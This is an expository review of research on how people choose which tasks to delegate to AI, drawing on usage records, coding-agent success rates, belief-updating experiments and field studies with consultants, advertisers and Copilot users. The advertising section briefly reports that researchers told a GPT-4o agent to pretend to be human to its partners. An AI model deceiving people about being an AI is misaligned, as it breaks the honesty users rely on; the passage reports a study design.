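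A large speedup is worth much less when a third of attempts fail. At 12 times the speed, an hour's work takes five minutes. If the user notices each failure at once and then does the job by hand, the average rises to about 25 minutes, a speedup of only 2.4. A high-school-level task sped up by a factor of 9 would have about the same average speedup if Claude succeeded on 69% of attempts. So three percentage points of reliability can matter as much as the difference between a ninefold and a twelvefold speedup, and a user who chooses tasks by how fast the AI finishes them will easily choose the wrong ones.

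The grades are based only on the transcript, so they don't reflect mistakes found later, such as an error a client discovers in a spreadsheet. The grader is also the same kind of model as the one that did the work, so it may miss the same errors. The records contain only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. If users avoid tasks they expect it to fail, its success rate in the records will be higher than its reliability across all their work. The records also can't show under-use, because they leave out tasks that people needlessly kept for themselves.

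### Chat, software and coding agents

What counts as success also depends on how people use Claude. In the November 2025 records, Appel and colleagues classed 52% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, in which the user learns something, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude. They classed 45% as automation, in which Claude does the task with little input from the user. Most of the API records were automation.

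In a chat, the user can split a long job into pieces and correct mistakes along the way, so a successful result is partly the user's work. Automated API tasks are a better measure of what happens when someone hands over the whole job. Good results from staff chatting with Claude don't mean that software sending it the same work unsupervised will do as well.

People also delegate more of the same task in Claude Code than in Claude's chat and Cowork products. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of that gap came from people giving Claude more freedom on the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in what they produced. When the product was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth,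 while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

This difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used Sonnet, its mid-range model, so a better model doesn't fully explain it. The users may still have differed, since people who choose a coding agent are probably more comfortable letting AI work with little supervision. But the comparison suggests that how much people delegate depends partly on the tool they use, not only on how reliably the AI does the task.

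### Experienced users

If people learn what to delegate, experienced users should succeed more often. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. It reports a 10% higher success rate for the experienced group, a gap of about 5 percentage points.

Experienced users might get better results because they bring more suitable tasks or because they handle the same tasks better. When Anthropic compared experienced and less experienced users within narrowly defined tasks, such as valuing a specific company, the gap fell from 5 points to about 3, so the choice of tasks seems to account for roughly 2 points. This split is rough because the gap rose to about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the country.

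Most of the advantage thus seems to come from how experienced users work with Claude. They were more likely to refine work with it over several rounds, and less likely to give it an instruction and leave it to finish alone. Over six months of use, people may learn more about how to supervise AI than about what to delegate.

The more experienced users may not have learned anything from using AI, since Anthropic's report compares different people instead of following the same ones over time. Suppose half of new users succeed 50% of the time, the other half succeed 70% of the time, and nobody ever improves. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the remaining users will average 63%, 3 points more than newcomers' 60%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that early adopters may have differed from later ones from the start. The randomised experiment by Yu and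 colleagues also gives reason for caution, because using AI did not make people's beliefs about its speed more accurate, though they used it for minutes, not months.

Users seem to match the model to the task. Paying users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus was 1.5 percentage points higher on Claude.ai and 2.8 points higher among API customers. But choosing the strongest model for difficult work requires only a rough sense of which tasks are harder, so users can do it well without knowing whether that model will succeed.

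### What users hope AI will take

For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. The last question asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. More than half also hoped for collaboration with AI on meaningful work, careers that still mattered, or new kinds of jobs. The two groups overlapped, since one answer could contain several themes.

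People wrote these answers in their own words, so their mentions of tedium are more spontaneous than the reasons workers picked from a list in WORKBank. But like the WORKBank ratings, the answers are weak evidence of what people would delegate to AI now, because someone imagining the economy in ten years has no reason to worry about the mistakes AI makes today.

The respondents were also unusual workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions during the study period, which removed people who had tried Claude and found little use for it.

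Users who automated more of their sessions thought AI could do a larger share of their work entirely on its own. Anthropic offers two explanations. People who hand over whole tasks may learn what AI can finish, or people who already think highly of AI may be more willing to hand tasks over. In the second case, heavy delegators could be overconfident, and it would be impossible to tell from their answers alone. Comparing each person's estimate with the success of their own sessions would help distinguish the two explanations.

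### OpenAI's success rates

Whether people delegate the right tasks depends on how reliable AI is at each kind of work, which averages across all users don't show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines where the coding agents its researchers use do well and badly. The figures, all OpenAI's estimates, appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

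| Delegated research work | Period | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

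Longer tasks failed more often, but they could still be better to delegate. At the midpoint of each range, a 46% chance of saving three hours is worth about 1.4 hours on average, while a 35% chance of saving six hours is worth 2.1. These averages don't subtract the time spent on prompting and checking, and a longer task may take much more checking.

People outside OpenAI also delegate long tasks. By May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than an hour, according to Virtualization Review (2026). A quarter had made at least one estimated at more than eight hours. These figures include anyone who made a single such request, so they don't measure how often people delegated long tasks.

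The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the improvement from March to October could come from better agents, better choices by researchers, or both. Suppose that in March agents succeeded on 40% of one half of the tasks and 6% of the other half, an average of 23%. If researchers had stopped delegating the second half, the success rate would have risen to 40% without any improvement in the agents. A rising success rate can therefore mean that people are learning what to delegate. It can also understate the agents' progress if people respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

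The 46% excludes tasks that agents finish with some human help. Delegating these may still be worthwhile if, for example, a researcher can rescue a six-hour job with a ten-minute correction. In an earlier post from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged success in that analysis, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the September success rates were too high.

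Even with a 25% success rate, researchers may have been right to delegate code for serving models. The three-hour job described earlier would still be worth handing over if they could catch every failure with a quick test, but not if faults often escaped the test and caused trouble later. Failed attempts also cost money, as the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October.

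### Are the more reliable tasks delegated more?

OpenAI's September post also tracked how much text agents produced for each kind of work its researchers gave them. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026 and continued to grow. By August, monitoring training runs and giving technical help had also grown notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

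The growth in delegated monitoring fits agents' 79% success rate on it. Users delegate little planning, which fits the complaints about agents' research judgement that The Rundown AI reports from OpenAI's interviews. The dominance of code seems to fit less well, because agents succeeded only 25% of the time on code for serving models, but they may do much better on other kinds of code.

The amount of text an agent produces is also a poor measure of how readily people delegate. An agent might write thousands of lines of code but only a short message to say that a training run looks healthy. More importantly, researchers may have more coding to do than monitoring. Suppose a team hands over 40 of its 100 hours of coding and 9 of its 10 hours of monitoring. Most of the delegated work is coding, even though the team delegates 90% of its monitoring and only 40% of its coding. To find out whether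 people more often delegate the tasks that agents do more reliably, OpenAI would also need to count the work its researchers did themselves.

The published records therefore give only modest support to the idea that people delegate what AI does reliably. People may also be delegating what they dislike. Watching a training run for faults sounds tedious, and many researchers presumably enjoy deciding what to study, so they would delegate monitoring and keep planning under either explanation. Comparing people who feel differently about the same task, as Ghia and colleagues did, would help to separate the two.

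## How people form beliefs about what AI can do

OpenAI can estimate how reliable its agents are from a large number of delegated tasks, but a worker has only her own results. In the first section's example, the AI is too unreliable for the accountant's invoices, but at 70% reliability it still has a 12% chance of getting all of her first six reconciliations right. The commentary is monthly, so she would need half a year to see six results.

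Workers learn from experience only about the tasks they give to AI. People who try it only on tasks they already think are safe may never discover that a newer system does other tasks well, which Gans calls an "abstention trap". Someone who gave up on AI for spreadsheets after a bad experience last year won't learn from their own use that it has improved.

People have to guess how AI will do on most tasks from the few they have seen it do. This works fairly well with a human colleague, since someone who can do calculus can almost always do arithmetic. It is less reliable with AI, which can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier, related one.

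### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks.

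For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. A statistical model fitted to their responses predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants generalised quite well from a person's answers but much worse from a language model's. In one case, a model correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped, which made people more confident about a nearly identical problem that the model then got wrong.

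Guesses about a model's abilities can make a better system more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers, while a user who concludes that the second can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, will get wrong answers a third of the time.

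Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match what each model got right, with heavier penalties for misplaced confidence as mistakes became more harmful. GPT-4 scored best for users who required 50% or 90% confidence before delegating. It came last only for users who required 99%, scoring 0.379 against the top model's 0.392. At that level, the score mostly measures how much people would trust a model on the questions it gets wrong and barely reflects that GPT-4 got fewer wrong, so GPT-4 could still have done less harm overall.

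One reason people misjudge AI, according to Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that they assume problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems and people solved 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people had no bearing on whether the AI solved it. Other participants then earned money for predicting the results. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, these participants' confidence in the AI fell by 3.2 points, when it should not have fallen at all. They also lost more confidence when the AI failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

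In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. The human was right on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20.

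When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and had it type out its replies like a chatbot, 55% of people chose the best option and 34% delegated everything to the AI. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best option and 15% delegated everything. Most people did learn, then, but a sizeable minority still over-delegated after 60 results. Over-delegating lost them only 1.2 correct answers out of 20. The researchers had also picked problems that made over-delegation likely, so the 34% is weak evidence of how common it is at work.

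If people judge AI by human standards, failures on easy tasks should also put them off using it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

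The two results may be compatible. Before participants bid, Anthis and colleagues showed them a summary of the tool's results, a kind of summary that workers rarely get. Participants therefore had less need to infer the tool's ability from which diagrams it had failed.

### Half a step at a time

Participants in the diagram experiment also reacted weakly to the number of failures. Going from one failure to five cut the expected reward by 20 cents, but the average bid fell only from 27 cents to 21. (They had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.)

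In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI changed after each answer it gave. They told 240 American adults that an AI assistant would help them with spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about images. Everyone did ten rounds of each task, in random order. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

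Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each result should change a belief. In this experiment, the change is

(f − m)/(n + t),

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and m is the belief before that result, updated by Bayes' rule so far. The number of results seen in the task, including this one, is t, and n is the number of earlier results that the starting belief is worth. To estimate n, Biswas and colleagues asked people at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong.

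Suppose someone starts at 60% and says she would go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. The 10-point gap means that one new result counts for a tenth of her updated belief, so her starting belief carries the weight of nine earlier results. If the AI gets its first answer wrong, then under Bayes' rule her belief should change by (0 − 0.60)/(9 + 1) = −0.06, to 54%. Participants' actual changes averaged 0.52 times those given by Bayes' rule, so a typical person would fall by about 3 points, to 57%.

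The next table continues this example to the end of each task, assuming that she always moves 52% as far as she should.

| | Grammar | Travel | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Belief at the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Belief after ten results, by Bayes' rule | 44% | 60% | 76% |
| **Belief after ten results, with half-sized steps** | **52%** | **60%** | **68%** |

After only ten results, even a perfect Bayesian with this starting belief would misjudge the AI's accuracy on grammar and images by 14 points. A worker who updates half as much after each result would be off by 22 points. She would think the AI is slightly better at images than at grammar, when it is three times as accurate at images.

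The main estimate compares people with their own answers to the two hypothetical questions, so they may have exaggerated how much one result would sway them. But when Biswas and colleagues used a standard value of n for some people whose answers made no sense, the slope hardly changed (0.47 to 0.49).

The half-sized step is also an average, and few actual steps were close to that size. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of results produced no change in the reported belief. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. Looking only at changed reports excludes the smallest reactions, so this doesn't prove that people reason like Bayesians when they pay attention. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. Still, the finding suggests that people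 often ignore a result and sometimes take it seriously. People who never moved the slider ended each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 for everyone else.

### From one task to the next

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Part of this is probably because some people are consistently more optimistic than others. When Biswas and colleagues compared people only with themselves, the carryover fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

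The random task order allows a better test because it randomized which version of the AI people met first. Beliefs do seem to carry over from one task to the next, but only slightly. For every 10 points of AI accuracy in the previous task, people's initial estimate of its accuracy in the next was about 0.9 points higher. Someone coming from images would start travel planning about 5 points more optimistic than someone coming from grammar.

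An AI's errors on one task can also change whether people delegate another task to it. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants got a simple rule for the easier crop and had to learn about the harder one from experience. When the AI was as good as possible on the easier crop but made systematic errors on the harder one, people delegated the easier crop less than if the AI had been good at both. When the errors were on the easier crop, people tended to delegate the harder crop more. An AI's errors can therefore put people off using it for unrelated work, or make it look like a specialist in the work they find difficult.

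People's beliefs about the AI did affect what they delegated. In the experiment with three tasks, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 23% for grammar, 15% for travel and 12% for images. The effect was smallest for images, where the AI was most reliable. Biswas and colleagues suggest that people already delegated most of the image questions, so a higher belief could not raise delegation much further. Another possibility is that people could often see at once whether they knew the answer to an image question, and so relied less on their general opinion of the AI.

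Among people with the same belief about the AI, 10 points more confidence in their own ability lowered the odds of delegating by about 14%. That is sensible if people judge their own ability accurately.

### Misjudging one's own ability

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people worked on classification tasks with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Either the person chose which items to pass to the AI, or the AI chose which items to pass to the person. The pair did better than the AI alone only when the AI delegated.

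The AI gained even from passing work to people who performed poorly, so those people must have been able to classify some items that it could not. They failed to use this advantage when they were the ones delegating. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they could not tell which items they would get right. Dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the failure, because *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy they had been given.

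Delegation can be much less accurate when people don't know which tasks they do well. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of classifying any image correctly. A person gets 95% right on 60 of 100 images and 30% right on the other 40, for a total of 69. If she keeps the 60 and delegates the 40, the pair gets 89 right. If she can't tell the two groups apart and keeps 60 images at random, the pair gets about 73, which is worse than the AI alone. Knowing both overall scores wouldn't help her choose which images to keep. It would only give her a reason to delegate all of them, for a total of 80.

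*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants tended to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own. They also expected AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When a worker and the AI disagree, she also has to judge how much the AI's answer adds to what she knows. Suppose the accountant is checking an invoice for fraud. The supplier is on the approved list, which suggests the invoice is genuine, but the bank details have changed and the amount is odd, so on balance she suspects fraud. The AI has looked only at the supplier's name and says the invoice is genuine. She has already considered the name, so if she treats the AI's answer as new evidence, she counts the name twice and may approve the payment.

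Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) modeled this problem in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. Their model measures evidence in log-odds, which can be added when the evidence is independent. Suppose the worker and the AI each have evidence that makes fraud three times as likely as not. If none of their evidence overlaps, the combined odds of fraud are 9 to 1, a 90% probability. If all of it overlaps, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. If half of it overlaps, each side's evidence should get two thirds of its full weight, giving odds of about 4.3 to 1, or 81%.

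The model describes the worker by how far she recognises the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence she already knows, and by her trust, β, which is 1 when she gives the AI's evidence its proper weight. If she ignores the overlap completely, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone when the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is one half when β is 1 and seven eighths when β is a quarter. Too little trust can therefore protect a worker who ignores the overlap.

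Kong and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then saw a reply from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated trust was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), so people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have.

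Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what people knew, so there was little overlap to overlook. Kong and colleagues could reject the idea that people ignored it completely, but could not estimate how much of it people recognised.

Giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight reduced people's accuracy much less than one might expect. If the AI is 95% likely to be right, someone who gives its evidence 0.285 of the proper weight will still follow it unless they are more than about 70% sure of a different answer, ignoring any overlap between their evidence and the AI's. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the evidence better followed it 92% of the time, but raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points, from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than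 people using their own judgement, probably because people could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

The estimate may also overstate people's distrust. To measure the strength of the AI's evidence, Kong and colleagues asked it each question up to 50 times and counted how often it was right. Participants saw only one reply, so they could not tell whether the AI would have answered that question correctly 48 times out of 50 or only 30. They probably gave the AI's answers too little weight partly because they didn't know which ones to trust, and encouraging people to trust AI more would not fix that.

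### Too much trust and too little

People in that experiment trusted AI too little, while a third of the chatbot group in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment delegated too much to it. One difference is that GPT-4o, the AI in the first experiment, got 88% of the questions right on its own, far more than the participants did, so nearly all the important mistakes were failures to follow it. In the mathematics experiment, the AI was worse than the human on half of the problems, which gave people more chances to delegate too much. Someone who couldn't tell which problems AI was good at would therefore seem to trust it too little in the first experiment and too much in the second.

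The two groups also faced different choices. Kong's participants had already committed to an answer, so following the AI meant admitting that their answer was wrong. Participants in the mathematics experiment chose between the AI and another person, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

People who judge AI by human standards can end up trusting it too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes in answers that were no less useful. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second.

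Slow learning can lead the same person both to over-delegate to AI and to under-use it. The worker in the table above ends up believing that the AI is 52% reliable on grammar and 68% on images, when the true figures are 30% and 90%. If mistakes do little harm and delegation is worthwhile above 50% reliability, she will delegate both tasks, though she should keep the grammar. If mistakes do serious harm and delegation is worthwhile only above 85%, she will keep both, though she should delegate the images.

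## Field experiments with consultants, marketing teams and office workers

Most jobs include tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly, so a worker who can't tell them apart has many chances to delegate the wrong ones. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied how much this matters among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

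### Consultants and a misleading case

About half of the consultants did 18 linked tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing a shoe for a neglected market and writing a press release. The researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at these tasks. Consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored about 40% higher on quality than those without it.

The other half got a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. Consultants had to recommend which of a clothing company's three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet seemed to favor one brand, but details in the notes pointed to another. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right one. With GPT-4, 70% did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, 60% did.

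Access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. More than a fifth of the people who would have been right without it must therefore have got the answer wrong with it, and the share is larger if it also helped anyone who would have been wrong. The introduction to prompting did not help people see that they should work this case out for themselves. It may even have lowered accuracy further, but with only about 125 people in each group, the 10-point gap could be due to chance.

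No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so the experiment can't show whether they would have delegated the shoe tasks to GPT-4 and done the brand case themselves. They only chose how far to rely on GPT-4 for the task they were given. It's also unclear from the accuracy figures why so many relied on it too much. They may have overrated it, or they may have wanted to avoid reading tedious interview notes.

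Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe two ways successful consultants divided work with GPT-4. "Centaurs" split a task into parts and did each part themselves or gave it to GPT-4, depending on which they thought would do it better. A centaur might work out the recommendation herself and have GPT-4 write it up. "Cyborgs" worked with GPT-4 throughout, starting a sentence for it to finish or asking it to justify its reasoning.

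Centaurs have to know in advance which parts of a task AI does well, while cyborgs can find out as they work, provided they notice the mistakes. The study doesn't show which approach protected people better from the misleading case, because the researchers describe both as patterns of successful use, and consultants who got the case wrong may have divided their work in the same ways.

The experiment took place in 2023, so its findings about AI's abilities are out of date, although the paper appeared in *Organization Science* only in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026). The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 was likely to fail it, so it does not show what current models get wrong. The findings about the consultants' behaviour may be less dated, because skilled professionals did worse with a plausible wrong answer than with no answer, and better models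 will still give some plausible wrong answers.

### Advertising with a human or an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) let people divide a job with AI however they liked. They gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes in October 2024 to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The participants were recruited through Prolific and were not marketing staff. Each worked in a shared workspace with a randomly assigned partner, either another participant or an AI agent built on GPT-4o.

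Every ad needed a picture and three short pieces of text. The agent could chat, write and edit the text, and either choose from seven stock pictures or generate new ones with OpenAI's Dall-E 3. Only the human could submit an ad. The researchers told the agent to pretend to be human and didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or AI until afterwards, but 94.5% of the people who had worked with the agent recognised it as AI.

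The next table compares the two kinds of team. The last three rows are calculated from the paper's totals and averages.

| | Two people | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Share of the text written by a person's partner | 50% | 58% |
| Human working time per ad | 10.5 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Human text edits per ad | 371 | 68 |
| Human image edits per ad | 6.3 | 5.3 |

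Ju and Aral report that people delegated 17% more work to AI than to a human partner. AI partners had a share of about 58% and human partners 50%. Before rounding, the gap was 8.3 percentage points, which is about 17% of 50%. But when two people write an ad together, their partners' shares must average 50%, however willing they are to delegate. The 58% also depends partly on the AI agent's behaviour. The software prompted it to consider acting every ten seconds, and it could insert a whole sentence at once. The researchers attributed sudden additions of more than ten characters to the AI, so they may have credited it with text that a person had pasted in.

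The number of edits is better evidence that people handed over the writing. For each finished ad, people with an AI partner made about 80% fewer text edits than pairs of people did.

### Better text and worse pictures

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

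Ju and Aral suggest that people may have delegated the text to the AI because it was good at text. Within the human-AI teams, when the AI wrote 10 percentage points more of the text, text ratings were about 0.03 points higher and image ratings were no lower. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. People who are comfortable with AI might both delegate more and write better instructions.

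If people were matching tasks to abilities, they should also have kept the pictures for themselves. They seem to have largely done so, since people with an AI partner made only about 15% fewer image edits per ad, compared with 80% fewer text edits. The researchers' measure of delegation can't confirm this because it covers only text.

The pictures made by people working with AI were still worse, however. Ju and Aral suggest that two people can argue about a picture until they find one they both like, which is hard to do with an AI that judges images poorly. In support of this, a smaller OpenAI model rated the two groups' pictures about equally, although human raters preferred those made by pairs of people. GPT-4o may also have been unable to tell which pictures people would like.

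Another possible reason is that each ad in the human-AI teams got a third less human time. A person working quickly with a helpful agent may settle for the first decent picture, which would lower image quality even if she never let the agent choose one. Having some people make ads alone would help separate the two explanations, but Ju and Aral didn't do this.

People in the human-AI teams also seem to have gained little from keeping the image work for themselves. Ten more human image edits were associated with an image rating only about 0.01 points higher, after accounting for other activity in the session. Edits are a crude measure of effort, though, because switching back and forth between two pictures counts as many edits.

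### Why people handed over the writing

People could have given AI the text without knowing that it was good at text. Writing three pieces of copy takes hundreds of keystrokes, while choosing a stock picture takes a click or two. In the first section's decision rule, T was larger for the writing, so delegating it would save more work even if the AI were equally reliable at both. Some people may also have enjoyed choosing pictures more, though nobody asked them whether they did.

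Most people seem to have arrived expecting AI to write, rather than waiting to see what it could do. In the first tenth of the session, people with an AI partner were already making only 8.5 text edits a minute, compared with about 21 for each member of a human pair. By late 2024, that expectation was reasonable.

Ju and Aral found some evidence that people learned within sessions. For each person, they compared the three minutes before the first message praising their partner's work with the three minutes after it. The AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, while a human partner's share did not rise. They conclude that people discovered what the AI could do and then delegated more. However, the researchers had also told the agent to get its partner's approval before taking any action, so a message such as "great idea" could have given it permission to start typing even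 if the person's opinion of the AI had not changed.

### The advertisements in public

In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time people then spent reading the report.

A statistical analysis suggests that the better text raised the click rate by about 1%. Only 0.14% of appearances led to a click, so this meant roughly one or two extra clicks per 100,000 appearances. Worse images may have added about 2 cents to the average cost of a click, which was $7.53, but that estimate could easily be due to chance. If people did divide the work badly, it had little effect on clicks or costs.

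Ads made with AI had more similar wording, and people who delegated more of the writing produced more typical ads. This may have been another drawback of delegation, one that ratings and clicks would not measure. It hardly matters to someone who needs a single ad, but a company may want to test many different ads to find out which works best.

### Office workers with Copilot

People in the advertising experiment did an assigned job, whereas *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 people doing their own jobs at 66 large firms. Half, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs including Outlook for email, Teams for meetings and Word for documents. The firms didn't require them to use it for any particular task.

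The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024, and each firm took part for six months. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, conducted the trial and used its own software to record how long people spent on different activities. The researchers could not see the content of the work.

The median worker who received Copilot used it in 39% of weeks. The table therefore gives both the average effect of receiving a licence and the estimated effect on regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. Bold figures are statistically significant.

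| | Average before the trial | Effect of a licence | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | **−1.3** | **−3.6** |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Working in Word, hours a week | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | **−42** | **−73** |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with one author | 158 | +1 | +1 |

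Time spent on email changed most. Regular users cut it by 31% but replied to about as many conversations as before. They also finished documents with several authors about 25% sooner, counting nights and weekends. Their time in meetings didn't fall, and the number of documents they completed didn't clearly increase.

### How much email time people saved

The estimate of 3.6 hours saved is probably too high. Dillon and colleagues divided the 1.3 hours by the increase in regular use that the licences caused, about 36 percentage points, which credits the whole saving to regular users. Suppose half of the people with licences used Copilot only occasionally and each saved half an hour a week. They would account for 0.25 of the 1.3 hours, and the saving for regular users would fall to about 2.9 hours.

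The software's measure of email time is also a problem, because it treated emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one session. Someone who spent an hour writing a report and opened an email every ten minutes would appear to spend the whole hour on email. If she got Copilot and started dealing with her messages in one block, her recorded email time would fall sharply even if she read and answered them no faster. Regular users did group their email into fewer sessions, so some of the measured saving may come from this change of habit.

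The change may still be valuable. Regular users gained about four hours a week of concentration time, which Dillon and colleagues define as stretches of at least half an hour without email during the working day. They also spent 0.8 hours less on email outside working hours.

### What workers could change alone

Workers used Copilot more often in Teams than in Outlook or Word, yet their time in meetings stayed the same. Copilot can write up a meeting or summarize what someone missed in the last ten minutes, but the person usually still has to attend. Workers who used it this way delegated the notes but still attended the meeting, so changes in time are a poor guide to what people delegate.

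Dillon and colleagues think email and meetings differ mainly because people can change how they handle email without asking anyone, while shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Usage across firms fits this explanation. In firms where few people used Copilot, those who did were especially likely to use it for email, and its use in meetings was more common in firms where overall use was high.

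Another explanation the researchers considered is that Copilot made meetings more useful, so people held more of them and used up any time saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, described this as just as likely as people using the saved time to clear their schedules. The later paper finds little change in the kinds of meetings people attended and no change in time spent in recurring ones, which is evidence against this explanation. But the researchers could not see what happened in meetings, so they would have missed a team that started using its weekly call to draft a proposal.

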